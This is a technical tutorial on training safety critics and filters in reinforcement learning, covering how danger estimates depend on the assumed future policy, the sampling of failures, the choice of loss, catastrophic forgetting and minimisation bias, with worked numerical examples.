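The danger of an action depends partly on what the agent does next. Anyone who measures danger by failure probability must therefore also decide which later behaviour to assume.

Suppose a robot can reach its goal by a long way or a short way. The long way fails 1 percent of the time. The short way leads to a ledge, where crossing fails 10 percent of the time and turning back fails 2 percent of the time. With a discount factor of 1, the long way scores 0.01. The short way scores 0.02 if the robot takes the safer action at the ledge, 0.06 if it chooses at random (0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.10), and 0.10 if it always crosses. Each score is correct for a robot that behaves that way. A *filter* is a rule that blocks any action whose estimated danger exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.05, it allows the short way only if the estimate assumes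 the robot will take the safer action at the ledge.

In training, this choice changes only one term in the failure-probability equation, the estimated danger of the next state, written V(s′) below. Builders compute V(s′) in four ways.

### The best possible continuation

$$V(s') = \min_{a'} Q_F(s',a')$$

Q-learning with a minimum in place of the maximum estimates the lowest failure probability that any policy could achieve after the action. Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) proved this in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* and applied the method to intensive-care records. If this probability is 1 for every available treatment, the patient is in a *dead end*, a state from which failure is certain whatever anyone does.

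When the estimate assumes the best possible future behaviour, a high score is strong evidence of danger, because even that behaviour would not avoid the harm. A low score shows only that some safe course of action exists. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) distinguishes states that are unsafe under every policy from states that are unsafe under a particular policy, which may fail to stay safe even where a better policy could. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends this kind of analysis to policies still in training.

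The target doesn't depend on the agent's current behaviour, so the correct value stays the same while the agent learns. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of independence to prove a safety guarantee. The guarantee relies on the largest set of states in which a system can stay safe forever, and on a perfect filter that intervenes only when an action could leave that set. Neither depends on the task policy, so the filtered system stays safe under any sequence of policies that training produces. The proof assumes that a perfect filter exists, and "safe" means a failure probability of exactly zero. In the ledge example, even the long way fails 1 percent of the time, so the starting point is outside the set and the guarantee doesn't apply.

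An estimate that assumes the best continuation is misleading when the agent doesn't follow it. For the robot that always crosses, it gives the short way a score of 0.02 when the real risk is 0.10. The textbook example is a grid whose shortest route runs along a cliff. In *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023), the agents act at random 30 percent of the time. Q-learning leads to a path right beside the cliff, while SARSA, whose target includes the random steps, leads to one further away. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the Q-learning agent keeps falling during training even though its Q-values describe the best route.

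A filter can make the estimate's assumption about future behaviour true by handing control to a *backup policy* whenever it refuses an action. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) describes a filter that lets a robot hand pursue its task until a violation is imminent, then runs the fallback action. With such a filter, the estimate must be correct for the backup policy actually installed. In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025) trained a safety policy in simulation, froze it together with its critic, and used the critic to decide when that policy should take over from another that was still learning. Freezing the safety policy keeps the critic from going out of date.

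The critic has to judge actions that the safety policy would not choose. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) gives the example of a robot handling a bag. The safety policy may never grasp the bag, so the training data rarely include examples of the robot dragging it along the table, but the critic must later score actions like this. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues reduced this problem by starting simulated episodes in many different situations.

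### The agent's current policy

$$V(s') = \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi}\left[Q_F(s',a')\right]$$

With the actor-critic target, the estimate is a forecast of how often the agent will fail if it keeps following its current policy. Engineers can compare this forecast with the failures they observe, and can use it in training to push the policy away from behaviour that the critic rates as dangerous.

The estimate for an early action includes the cost of mistakes the policy would make later. For the robot that always crosses, the short way scores 0.10, so the filter blocks it at the start, although blocking only the crossing would have been enough. Once a filter is running, the robot no longer follows the policy that the estimate assumes.

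Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, proved that this mismatch errs on the side of caution. Their agent is a language model, and each action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. The value is the probability that the finished response will be safe if the model continues without a filter. The filter removes every token whose value is below a threshold. The filtered model is at least as safe as the values indicate, because a state's value is an average over the next options, and removing the worst options cannot lower an average. At the ledge, the coin-tossing robot's danger estimate of 0.06 is the average of 0.02 and 0.10, and the filter removes the 0.10.

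The proof requires exact values and at least one remaining option in every state the filtered agent can reach. The robot that always crosses has no option left. Caution also causes needless intervention. Einbinder and colleagues showed that the share of safe responses affected is at most c/(1 − c) times the average odds of an unsafe response, where c is the threshold. If one response in ten is unsafe on every prompt, the limit is about 11 percent at a threshold of 0.5 and 3 percent at 0.2.

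### When the agent changes faster than the estimate

An estimate for the current policy goes out of date whenever learning changes that policy. Suppose the robot used to turn back at the ledge and has now learned that crossing brings more reward. The score of the short way is still 0.02, while the true risk has risen to 0.10. With a learning rate of 0.1, the score needs five updates to pass the threshold of 0.05. If the ledge were fifty steps away instead of one, the change would also have to propagate back through fifty states. Until the score passes the threshold, the filter accepts an action it should reject.

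One remedy is to change the policy slowly. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, put a limit δ on each policy update, measured by how much the probabilities of the actions may shift. They proved that the new policy's failure probability exceeds the intended limit by no more than a sampling error plus this term:

$$\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

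Here ε_C is the largest change in expected danger, over all states, that the new policy's choice of action causes. The term shrinks with δ, which is the reason to keep updates small, but it gives a weak numerical guarantee. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the term equals 1,400 times ε_C, so ε_C would have to stay below 0.00004 to keep it under 0.05.

A stale critic may do little harm in practice if its early training was good. In a simulated task in which a robot arm pulls one block out from among others, Thananjeyan and colleagues stopped updating the critic and the backup policy once the robot started learning the task. This hurt performance much less than leaving out the earlier training on recorded failures. The result comes from one task, and a policy that moved further from the recorded situations could do worse.

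### The policy that produced the data

$$V(s') = Q_F(s', a'_{\text{recorded}})$$

*Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) applies the SARSA target to stored records to learn the value of whatever policy collected the data. The network never has to score an action that nobody took, which makes this target attractive when the only data are old driving or hospital records. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a family of methods that estimate this value carefully and then improve the policy only once.

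The estimate describes what usually happened after an action when the people in the records continued in their usual way. It can be used to warn those people, but it may be too high or too low for anyone else. If the records come from experts who always turned back at the ledge, the short way scores 0.02, but a novice who crosses faces a risk of 0.10. Records from several people can produce an estimate that is wrong for all of them. If one driver always crosses, another always turns back, and both visit the ledge equally often, the short way scores 0.06, the average of their two risks. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Q-Function Regularization* (2023) reports a slight difference between the value learned from mixed data and the value of one of the policies that produced the data, and gives this mixing as a possible cause.

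Improving the policy only once can also miss the safest plan. Suppose the long way failed 3 percent of the time, and the records came from coin-tossing robots. The short way would score 0.06, so an agent that picks the lower score would take the long way. Yet taking the short way and then turning back fails only 2 percent of the time.

### Why reckless early data make careful actions look dangerous

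An agent in training starts out almost random and becomes careful later, so its data is mixed. Srinivasan and colleagues argue that a critic trained on all of this data can be too pessimistic. In the early data, reckless actions often followed careful ones, which makes the careful ones look dangerous.

Suppose the data contain 100 visits to the ledge. An early version of the robot crossed in 80 of them, and the present version turned back in the other 20. If the target uses the recorded next actions, the short way gets a score of 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.084, although the present robot would fail only 2 percent of the time. The filter blocks the short way, so the robot stops visiting the ledge and never collects the data that would correct the score.

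The argument is strongest for targets that use recorded next actions. A record of one step is good evidence whichever version of the robot took it, because the ledge is equally slippery for all of them. If the program instead draws the next action from the current policy, the 80 old visits still help it learn that crossing fails 10 percent of the time, and the short way scores 0.02. Even so, Srinivasan and colleagues trained their critic on a small separate buffer of recent runs and found that this seemed to give better estimates. A likely reason is that a network is most accurate in the situations its data contain most often.

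Discarding old data may make the critic worse at recognising failures, because they become rare as the agent improves. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) therefore store unsafe samples from a simulated four-legged robot in a separate buffer and draw a fixed share of every training batch from it. *FAITH* (2026) also keeps earlier unsafe transitions as its task policy changes.

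However, Ju and colleagues train their critic on labels that record whether the robot actually fell within a certain number of steps. An old label reflects the mistakes of an earlier policy, so it can bring back the pessimism that Srinivasan and colleagues describe. Ju and colleagues give less weight to labels for more distant falls, because these are less certain. This should also soften the pessimism, since a better policy is more likely to prevent a fall that is many steps away.

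### The policy as corrected by the filter

Srinivasan and colleagues' answer to the pessimism is to train the critic under the policy that it filters. The next action comes from a corrected policy, written π̄, which keeps only the actions of π that score no more than the threshold ε:

$$V(s') = \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \bar{\pi}}\left[Q_F(s',a')\right], \qquad \bar{\pi}(a \mid s) \propto \begin{cases} \pi(a \mid s) & \text{if } Q_F(s,a) \le \epsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

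With a threshold of 0.05, the coin-tossing robot isn't allowed to cross, so it turns back and the short way scores 0.02. With a threshold of 0.15, it is allowed to cross, and the short way scores 0.06. Changing the threshold therefore changes the scores as well as which actions the filter allows. Thananjeyan and colleagues use a variant in which a backup policy replaces each refused action, so the variant also covers the robot that always crosses. They train the critic on data from the combined system because the task policy never acts without the filter.

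The estimate predicts the failure rate of the whole system, which is what an operator usually wants to know. The prediction no longer holds if someone switches off the filter, changes the threshold or installs a different backup policy.

The definition is circular because the scores depend on which actions the filter allows, which in turn depends on the scores. Srinivasan and colleagues proved that the filtered policy's discounted failure probability stays within the threshold, but only under assumptions they did not impose in their experiments. The critic must be exact, and its training data must cover everything the agent meets later. Every safe state must offer an action that can lead to another safe state, which is not true of a car about to hit a wall. Any step that can end directly in failure must do so with a probability above the threshold. Turning back at the ledge breaks this last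 condition because it fails 2 percent of the time and the threshold is 5 percent. The filter allows such small risks, and they add up over repeated decisions.

Because the score and the filter depend on each other, the score can also settle at more than one value. Suppose a robot on a platform can stand still, which is safe, or jump, which fails half the time. The filter blocks any action that scores above 0.05. If it blocks both, the backup policy makes an emergency stop, which topples the robot 20 percent of the time. The discount factor is 0.99. If standing still has a score of 0, the filter always allows it, the robot never falls, and the score is right. If the score starts at 0.3, the filter blocks standing still, the backup policy takes over, and the target becomes 0.99 × 0.20 = 0.198. That is still above the threshold, so the filter keeps blocking standing still and the score settles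 at 0.198, which is accurate for a system that is needlessly dangerous.

Srinivasan and colleagues ran into a related problem in practice. Early in training, their critic gave most actions a high estimated probability of failure, so the filter rejected many safe ones. They therefore collected data with the filtered policy but used the unfiltered policy to choose the next actions in the target. For the coin-tossing robot, this kind of target gives an estimate of 0.06 for the short way back.

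In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) train a filter inside a learned model of the environment until it passes a test, then train the control policy with that filter in place, and then retrain both from scratch with the new data. The value they learn for the filter already includes the filter's corrections. But each filter trains alongside the previous round's control policy, so it is always one round behind the policy it has to correct.

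## Gathering failures and training the network

If the training data contain no failures, a safety critic can reach zero error by outputting 0 for every action. The training loop is close to that of the game-playing network, and most of the extra work is in finding failures, keeping them and weighting them correctly.

1. Label every state as a failure, *f* = 1, or not, *f* = 0.
2. Collect records of state, action, label and next state, and store the failures in a buffer of their own.
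3. Draw a batch, with a fixed share from the failure buffer.
4. Compute a target *y* for each record. It is 1 if the state is a failure and γV(s′) otherwise, where V(s′) comes from the target network.
5. Adjust the weights so that the estimate for the recorded state and action moves closer to *y*.
6. Update the target network, then return to step 2, or to step 3 if the data are fixed.

Labels are easiest to get when a sensor or simulator measures the harm. In a simulated task where a robot arm lifts one block from between two others, Nakamura and colleagues counted a block as fallen once it leaned to within 1 radian (57 degrees) of the table. They had no such measurement for spilled sweets, so they labelled the camera images by hand. Sometimes people can judge only a whole run. For this case, *TraCeS* (2025) describes an estimator that gives every step a factor and multiplies the factors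 to get the probability that the run contains no violation. Training compares that product with the run's single label, and a factor well below 1 then marks a step where the run probably went wrong.

Two mistakes in the records can make the targets wrong. The first is to stop recording one step before the failure state. That state needs its own record, with any action, because only that record has a target of 1, and without it no target comes from a real failure. The second is to treat a run that reached its time limit as one that ended safely. Its last record should use γV(s′) like any other, since a target of 0 would teach the network that the last action carried no danger.

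For step 6, the program can copy the weights to the target network at intervals, as in the Atari experiments, or move the target network a small fraction of the way toward the trained network after every update, which avoids sudden jumps. With a fraction of 0.005, half of any gap between the two networks closes in about 138 updates.

### Where the failures come from

Ju and colleagues trained the critic for their four-legged robot in simulation, where a robot can fall thousands of times without harm. Simulated falls may differ from real ones, so the researchers suggest refining the critic later with data from real robots.

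On real hardware, people can stage the failures. Thananjeyan and colleagues trained their critic and backup policy on a small number of controlled violations before the robot started its task. Such demonstrations need to show only how things go wrong, not how to do the task well. For the bag of sweets, Nakamura and colleagues recorded 1,300 runs: 1,000 with random movements, 150 in which a person lifted the bag without a spill, and 150 in which sweets fell onto the table. Without the careful lifts, the network could learn that lifting the bag is always dangerous. Staged failures cover only the accidents that people thought of in advance.

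Other failures can be taken from accident logs, but the logs often come from a different machine, or from the same machine before its parts wore out. The same states still count as failures, but the behaviour that leads to them changes. Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *MESA*, trained a critic on logs from many simulated variants of a robot and chose its starting weights so that a few updates would adapt it to a new variant. This reduced the new variant's violations by up to half, using 10 to 100 times less data from that variant than the logs contained. The logs consisted largely of violations, so the critic started out pessimistic. Luo and colleagues consider this an advantage because the pessimism prevents early accidents and eases as the robot gathers experience. It can ease only if the filter still lets the robot try actions that the critic rates as dangerous.

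A critic trained only on fixed records can miss many unsafe actions. On three tasks in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026), the critic rated the action safe in 12.5 to 25.7 percent of the steps that preceded a violation. These ratings were not necessarily all errors, because the policy's later actions may have turned a safe situation into a violation.

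A learned world model can add to the recorded failures by generating new runs. *CorrectionPlanner* (2026) trains a collision critic for a driving system on rollouts from the driving policy and a world model. For a simulated car, Nakamura and colleagues started every generated run from a recorded observation and stopped it after 25 steps to keep the predictions from drifting too far from the data. Their critic wrongly rated 0.3 percent of all states as safe and 2.1 percent as unsafe. A critic with access to the car's true position and heading wrongly rated 1.1 percent as safe and 0.8 percent as unsafe. However, the car's state had only three variables, and richer scenes are harder to predict.

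### Rare failures and oversampling

A system that works well rarely fails, so its data contain few failures. If one transition in 10,000 is a failure and the program samples batches of 64 uniformly, a failure appears about once every 156 batches. In the other batches, the targets come entirely from the network's own estimates. A network that outputs 0 everywhere would have a mean squared error of only 0.0001.

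The usual remedy for scarce failures is to sample them more often during training. Ju and colleagues do this with their buffer of unsafe samples. In the block task, Nakamura and colleagues took a tenth of each batch from 200 demonstrations of safe and unsafe behaviour.

But oversampling changes the estimate. Suppose an action fails 1 percent of the time, and the program draws its failures ten times as often as its other outcomes. For every 990 safe records, the batches then contain 100 failures instead of 10, and the network learns a failure probability of 100/1,090, or about 9 percent. If the true chance is *p* and failures appear *k* times too often, the network learns

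$$\tilde p = \frac{kp}{kp + 1 - p}$$

| True chance of failure | Estimate with failures drawn 10 times as often | Estimate with failures drawn 99 times as often |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.0% |
| 1% | 9.2% | 50% |
| 10% | 53% | 92% |
| 50% | 91% | 99% |

Actions keep their order in this table, so an agent that picks the least dangerous one still picks correctly. However, a threshold on the estimates no longer corresponds to the same level of true risk. A filter with a 5 percent limit, for example, would block the action whose true risk is 1 percent.

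The simplest correction is to multiply the loss of every oversampled failure by 1/*k*. Ten copies then count as much as one, and the estimate returns to 1 percent, but failures still appear in the batches often. Alternatively, engineers can convert the output after training:

$$p = \frac{\tilde p}{\tilde p + k(1 - \tilde p)}$$

This conversion works for a classifier that predicts failure in a single step, but not for a bootstrapped estimate, because the distortion from oversampling accumulates across steps. Suppose a robot takes 50 steps, each with a 1 percent chance of failure, and the discount factor is 1. The true probability that it fails at some point is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 percent. With tenfold oversampling, each step appears to have a 9.2 percent risk, and the estimate for the whole walk rises to 99 percent. The conversion lowers it only to 92 percent. A bootstrapped critic therefore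 needs the correction inside the loss.

The program can also avoid the bias by oversampling situations instead of outcomes. If it draws more records of a slippery corner, including the runs that got round it safely, the share of failures for each action there stays the same. *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (2026) trains a classifier to predict violations over a short horizon, without reweighting or resampling the data. This keeps the output tied to the true frequency of violations, but a rare violation has little influence on the network's weights.

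### Loss and output

Thananjeyan and colleagues train their critic with the squared error between the estimate *q* and the target *y*. The main alternative is cross-entropy, the standard loss for yes-or-no classification:

$$L = -\left[\,y \log q + (1-y)\log(1-q)\,\right]$$

It also works when *y* is a fraction such as 0.05, as bootstrapped targets usually are. With unlimited data and a network that could represent any function, both losses would give the same estimate, the average of the targets. The losses differ when the network has to trade errors in one situation against errors in another, as Ayoub, Wang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Switching the Loss Reduces the Cost in Batch Reinforcement Learning*.

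Squared error depends only on the size of the gap between the estimated and true risk. Estimating a 1 percent risk as 0.01 percent adds about as much loss as estimating a 50 percent risk as 51 percent, although the first mistake makes an action look a hundred times safer than it is. Under cross-entropy, the first mistake adds about 180 times as much loss as the second.

Cross-entropy needs an estimate between 0 and 1, so the network can end with a *sigmoid*, a function that maps any number into that range. This prevents impossible probabilities such as −0.03 or 1.2 and keeps the estimates from growing without limit as they did in the two-state example, but they can still drift incorrectly to 1.

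A network with a sigmoid output corrects confident mistakes much faster when trained with cross-entropy than with squared error. Suppose the network outputs 0.0001 for a state that turns out to be a failure. The sigmoid is almost flat there, so the squared error's gradient with respect to the sigmoid's input is only about 0.0002. The cross-entropy gradient is about 1, or 5,000 times as large.

Ayoub, Wang and colleagues proved that, with cross-entropy loss, finding a good policy takes less data as the best policy's expected cost approaches zero. In one test, a car had to reach a hilltop, and only one of up to 30,000 recorded random runs had succeeded. Training with cross-entropy still produced a near-optimal policy, with a much lower cost than the policy trained with squared error. On two Atari games, cross-entropy did better than squared error in Seaquest and about the same in Asterix.

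*Rectifying Regression in Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Szepesvári and colleagues, 2025) includes a pendulum experiment that is closer to a safety critic, because the only signal was a penalty for falling. The training data came from random actions, which usually let the pendulum fall after about six steps, but the test lasted 3,000 steps. With a coarse description of the state, cross-entropy produced fewer failures than squared error. With a finer description, the losses performed similarly, though cross-entropy learned fastest.

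The same work includes a constructed example in which one situation appears on average once in the whole dataset. With a probability of at least 18 percent, the cross-entropy estimate for that situation is off by 0.5, even though the average error over all situations is tiny. A small average error is enough to earn nearly the best reward, but a safety critic must also be accurate in rare situations.

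*Start Classifying* (2026) provides evidence from a different field, language models that solve mathematics problems. Its critic reads an unfinished solution and predicts the probability that the final answer will be correct. The method, HL-Gauss, divides the range of values into 101 bins, and the network outputs a probability for each. The training target is a small bell curve around the observed value instead of a single bin. The estimate is the average of the bin centres, weighted by their probabilities.

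HL-Gauss reduced the largest calibration error in any group of predictions from 42 to 30 percentage points, which is still large. The gain was greatest where success was unlikely. In those cases the squared-error critic overestimated the chance of success, an error that would make a safety critic underestimate danger. Classification alone doesn't explain the improvement in problem solving, since models trained with a plain two-outcome cross-entropy critic solved 15.5 percent of the problems on average, compared with 15.9 percent for squared error and 18.7 percent for HL-Gauss. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) also uses HL-Gauss for its critic, to stabilize training.

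A sigmoid output with cross-entropy loss is the natural first choice for predicting a failure probability, and HL-Gauss is worth testing against it. HL-Gauss also suits costs and margins if their range is known in advance.

### How an agent forgets its catastrophes

An agent that learns to avoid failure stops producing examples of it. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) showed that ordinary deep Q-networks then return to their old mistakes. Once the replay buffer has discarded the records of failure, nothing in the data keeps the values of the fatal actions low, and they drift as the shared weights adapt to other states. A table doesn't have this problem because its entries share no weights. A larger penalty doesn't help the network, because the penalty disappears along with the records. Keeping every record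 isn't enough either, because failures become an ever smaller share of the data.

The simplest demonstration is a game called Adventure Seeker. A player stands on a hill that rises to the right, at a position between 0 and 1. Every move shifts the player 0.01 to the left or right, plus random noise of about the same size. The reward equals the position, so the player earns more higher up, but going past either end makes the player fall and ends the episode. The best policy is to move right below some threshold position and left above it. The deep Q-network quickly learned to avoid the edge, but with more training it collapsed into a policy that always moves right, and it kept falling periodically.

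Lipton and colleagues added a second network, the *fear model*, which takes a state and predicts whether a catastrophe will follow within *k* steps. Whenever a catastrophe occurs, the program adds the last *k* states before it to a danger buffer and the earlier states of that episode to a safe buffer. The fear model trains on batches drawn half from each, with the labels 1 and 0. The danger buffer never discards anything, which is practical because catastrophes are rare. The fear model's output *F* then lowers the Q-network's target:

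$$y = r + \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - \lambda F(s')$$

The *fear factor* λ sets the size of the penalty. It rises gradually from 0, because large values gave more stable training that way.

In Adventure Seeker, with *k* = 5 and λ = 40, all the agents with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs. In the cart-and-pole task, *k* = 5 was too short. On the bad runs, the fear model predicted danger only during the last five moves, when the pole could no longer be saved. With *k* = 20, the agents did far better than plain deep Q-networks. Lipton and colleagues also tried drawing the catastrophic states more often from the ordinary buffer, but this didn't improve on the plain network. They concluded that the agent needs a danger zone so that it gets a warning before the catastrophe.

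The results were less uniform in the Atari games, where every lost life counted as a catastrophe. Agents with a fear model scored higher than those without one in all three games. They also lost fewer lives in Asteroids, but in Seaquest they lost lives about as often. Lipton and colleagues suspect the Seaquest agents had learned to trade lives for points. This can happen with any method that turns danger into a penalty on the reward.

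They also proved that a perfect fear model lowers the average reward by at most λε, where ε is the probability that the best policy enters the danger zone. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so with λ = 40 the guarantee is informative only if ε is below 2.5 percent.

The fear model's output is not a calibrated probability, because half of every training batch comes from the danger buffer. If 1 percent of all states are danger states, they appear 99 times too often relative to safe states, and a state with a true risk of 1 percent gets a score of 50 percent. This matters little for a penalty tuned by hand, but it would matter for a filter with a fixed limit.

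### Direct classifiers and bootstrapped estimates

The fear model is a *direct classifier* that learns from what happened later in the recorded run, not from its own estimate for the next state. It therefore needs no target network, and its estimates can't feed back into its targets and diverge. Its output is simply the chance of failure within a stated number of steps, with no discount factor to distort it.

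Computing the labels requires whole runs rather than single transitions. If a run breaks off before the horizon has passed, its last states have no known label, so the program has to leave them out. Unlike single transitions, the labels also go out of date when the policy changes.

A bootstrapped critic can also combine evidence from different runs. Suppose the robot that always crosses the ledge has taken the short way ten times and never fallen. If the risk at the ledge is 10 percent, ten safe crossings in a row happen about a third of the time. Another thousand runs reached the same ledge from other directions, and 100 of them ended in a fall. A direct classifier trained on these runs has only ten safe examples of the short way, so it gives it a risk near zero. A bootstrapped critic uses the ledge's score as the target for the step that leads there, so it gives the short way a risk of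 about 10 percent. Any error in the ledge's score would also affect the score for the short way.

Bootstrapping can also give earlier warnings. In one of Nakamura and colleagues' recorded block runs, their failure classifier, which classifies only the present state, detected a failure at step 28, when the blocks had fallen over. The value network trained on that classifier's output flagged the run as unsafe at step 14, when the blocks began to tip. A direct classifier can warn as early only if its horizon covers the whole fall.

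A longer horizon makes the classifier harder to train, because more can happen between the state and the failure. Ju and colleagues trained classifiers with different horizons on flat ground and tested them on flat and uneven ground, with stronger pushes than in training. A horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, worked best overall. With 50 steps, the classifier tended to be too cautious, the filter intervened more often, and performance usually fell. They also added a loss term that penalises a sharp drop in the safety score between consecutive steps of a safe run. This gives the classifier some of the consistency over time that bootstrapping provides, while its labels still come from recorded outcomes.

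## Why danger is underestimated when the lowest estimate is chosen

A critic trained on plenty of correctly weighted failures can still underestimate the danger of actions. If the training target assumes the best possible continuation, it uses the lowest estimated danger among the next actions, and the lowest of several imperfect estimates is usually too low. This error is called *minimisation bias*.

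### The lowest of several noisy estimates

Suppose a state has two actions, each with a true danger of 0.10. The network's estimate for each action is equally likely to be 0.05 too high or 0.05 too low, and the two errors are independent. The lowest estimate is 0.15 only when both are too high, which happens in one case out of four. In the other three cases, it is 0.05. The lowest estimate therefore averages (0.15 + 3 × 0.05) / 4 = 0.075, below the true danger of 0.10. Each estimate is right on average, but taking the lowest favours estimates that are too low.

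More actions give more chances of a large downward error. Suppose there are 25 actions, each with a true danger of 0.10 and an independent error spread evenly between −0.05 and +0.05. All the estimates then lie between 0.05 and 0.15. On average, 25 random points divide that range into 26 equal gaps, so the lowest estimate averages 0.05 + 0.10/26, or about 0.054. It can exceed the true value only if all 25 errors are positive, which happens about once in 34 million times. For *m* actions with errors of up to ε in either direction,

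$$\text{average lowest estimate} = \text{true danger} - \varepsilon\,\frac{m-1}{m+1}$$

The gap is 0.017 for two actions, 0.041 for ten and 0.046 for 25.

The bias is largest where all actions are about equally dangerous. If one of the 25 actions had a true danger of 0.02 and the rest stayed at 0.10, its estimate would nearly always be the lowest, and that lowest estimate would be only about 0.001 too low on average. The estimate is therefore least reliable in states where no action stands out as safe, and those are the states where accuracy matters most for a filter.

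The lowest estimate can be too low even when the errors aren't independent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) proves a minimum size for the overestimate when the highest reward estimate is chosen, and the same bound applies to the underestimate when the lowest danger estimate is chosen. If all *m* actions in a state are equally dangerous, and the errors in their estimates add up to zero and have mean square C, then the lowest estimate is too low by at least √(C/(m−1)). In the example with 25 actions, that is about 0.006. This holds whether the errors come from random outcomes, a network that is too simple, or targets that are still changing.

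### How the error reaches earlier states

Bootstrapping passes this underestimate back to earlier states. Suppose a chain of states leads to the state with 25 actions, and each state in the chain also has 25 actions, all leading to the next state. With a discount factor of 1, the true danger is 0.10 in every state. One state back, the target for every action averages 0.054. If the network makes new errors of the same size there, the lowest estimate in that state averages 0.054 − 0.046 = 0.008. This becomes the target two states back, where the true danger is still 0.10.

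When the program learns about rewards, it takes a maximum, and the same process makes its estimates too high. *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning* (Thrun and Schwartz, 1993) identified this overestimation as a prime source of failures when Q-learning is combined with networks, and derived the formula above. *Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) showed that random outcomes are enough to cause overestimation even when the program uses a table. In its roulette simulation, the player could place any of 170 bets or walk away, and nearly every one-dollar bet lost about five cents on average. After 100,000 rounds of updates, one version of Q-learning valued every bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. Enough further data would correct the estimates in a table, but a network can go on making errors.

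Van Hasselt and colleagues found the bias in deep Q-networks as well. They compared the average estimates on Atari games with the discounted scores the trained agents actually earned. The estimates were consistently too high, sometimes vastly, and in some games the agent's scores fell when the overestimation began.

A bias that is equal for all actions does little harm to a reward-seeking agent because it does not change their ranking. A danger estimate, however, has to be compared with a fixed limit, as *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) points out. If the limit is 0.07, a filter should refuse all 25 actions with a true danger of 0.10. But the lowest of their estimates averages 0.054, so at least one action will usually pass.

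### When the actor does the minimising

In actor-critic methods, the target contains no explicit minimum, but the actor can have the same effect. Many methods that limit an expected cumulative cost train the actor to maximise

$$Q_R(s,a) - \lambda\,\left(Q_C(s,a) - d\right)$$

where Q_R is the reward critic's estimate, Q_C is the cost critic's, *d* is the limit and λ is a penalty weight. The program raises λ while the estimated cost is above the limit and lowers it otherwise. Whenever λ is above zero, the actor shifts towards actions with low cost estimates, and some of those are low only by mistake.

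Underestimating the cost also distorts the penalty λ, as Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*. If the true cost is 30, the limit is 25 and the estimate is 20, the program lowers λ when it should raise it. Wu and colleagues tested a standard method of this kind that learns from stored data. They ran the current policy for 100 episodes, averaged the discounted costs, and compared the result with the critic's estimate. On both tasks they show, the critic severely underestimated the cost and the agent did poorly at staying within the limit.

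Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, made the same comparison with 1,000 episodes for two standard methods, CPO and PID Lagrangian. CPO restricts each policy update so that the estimated cost stays under the limit, and PID Lagrangian adjusts λ with a feedback rule from control engineering. During training, both methods' cost estimates were consistently and significantly below the true costs across several tasks. Old data can't explain the gap, because both methods learn from fresh data collected by the current policy.

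Gao and colleagues attribute the gap to the minimisation, and the frequent violations during training to the gap. But the comparison measures only the size of the gap, which could have another cause. A cost critic whose outputs start near zero will underestimate until it has seen enough costs, even without minimisation. Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) report this pattern in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, for navigation tasks where costs are rare. Their critic underestimated the cost early in training, when the agent also broke the limit, and the gap later closed. They consider this bias the main obstacle in such tasks, ahead of the way the agent explores. More records of failure help a critic that has seen too few costs, but correcting the minimisation bias requires a different target.

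### Double estimators

Taking the minimum causes a bias because the same estimates both choose the action and provide its value. Van Hasselt's remedy is to train two sets of estimates on separate data, using one to choose the action that looks safest and the other to provide its value. In the example with 25 equally dangerous actions, the second set's error for the chosen action is as likely to be positive as negative, so its estimate averages 0.10.

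If the actions are not equally dangerous, the double estimator instead overestimates the minimum danger, which is the more cautious error. At the ledge, turning back fails 2 percent of the time and crossing fails 10 percent. Suppose errors in the first set of estimates make crossing look safer one time in five. The second set's estimate for the chosen action then averages 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.036, above the true minimum of 0.02. Van Hasselt proved that the double estimator always errs in this direction unless the chosen action is certain to be one of the best.

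Van Hasselt and colleagues adapted the idea to deep Q-networks without adding a network. In their Double DQN, the current network chooses the action and the target network values it. For a state that is not a failure, the danger version of the target is

$$y = \gamma\, Q_F\!\left(s',\ \arg\min_{a'} Q_F(s',a';\theta);\ \theta^{-}\right)$$

Double DQN needs almost no extra computation, and in Atari tests it brought the estimates much closer to the true values. But its target network is an older copy of the current one, so the two tend to make the same mistakes. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) found in *Deep Double Q-learning* that Double DQN still overestimated reward in all but one of 57 Atari games.

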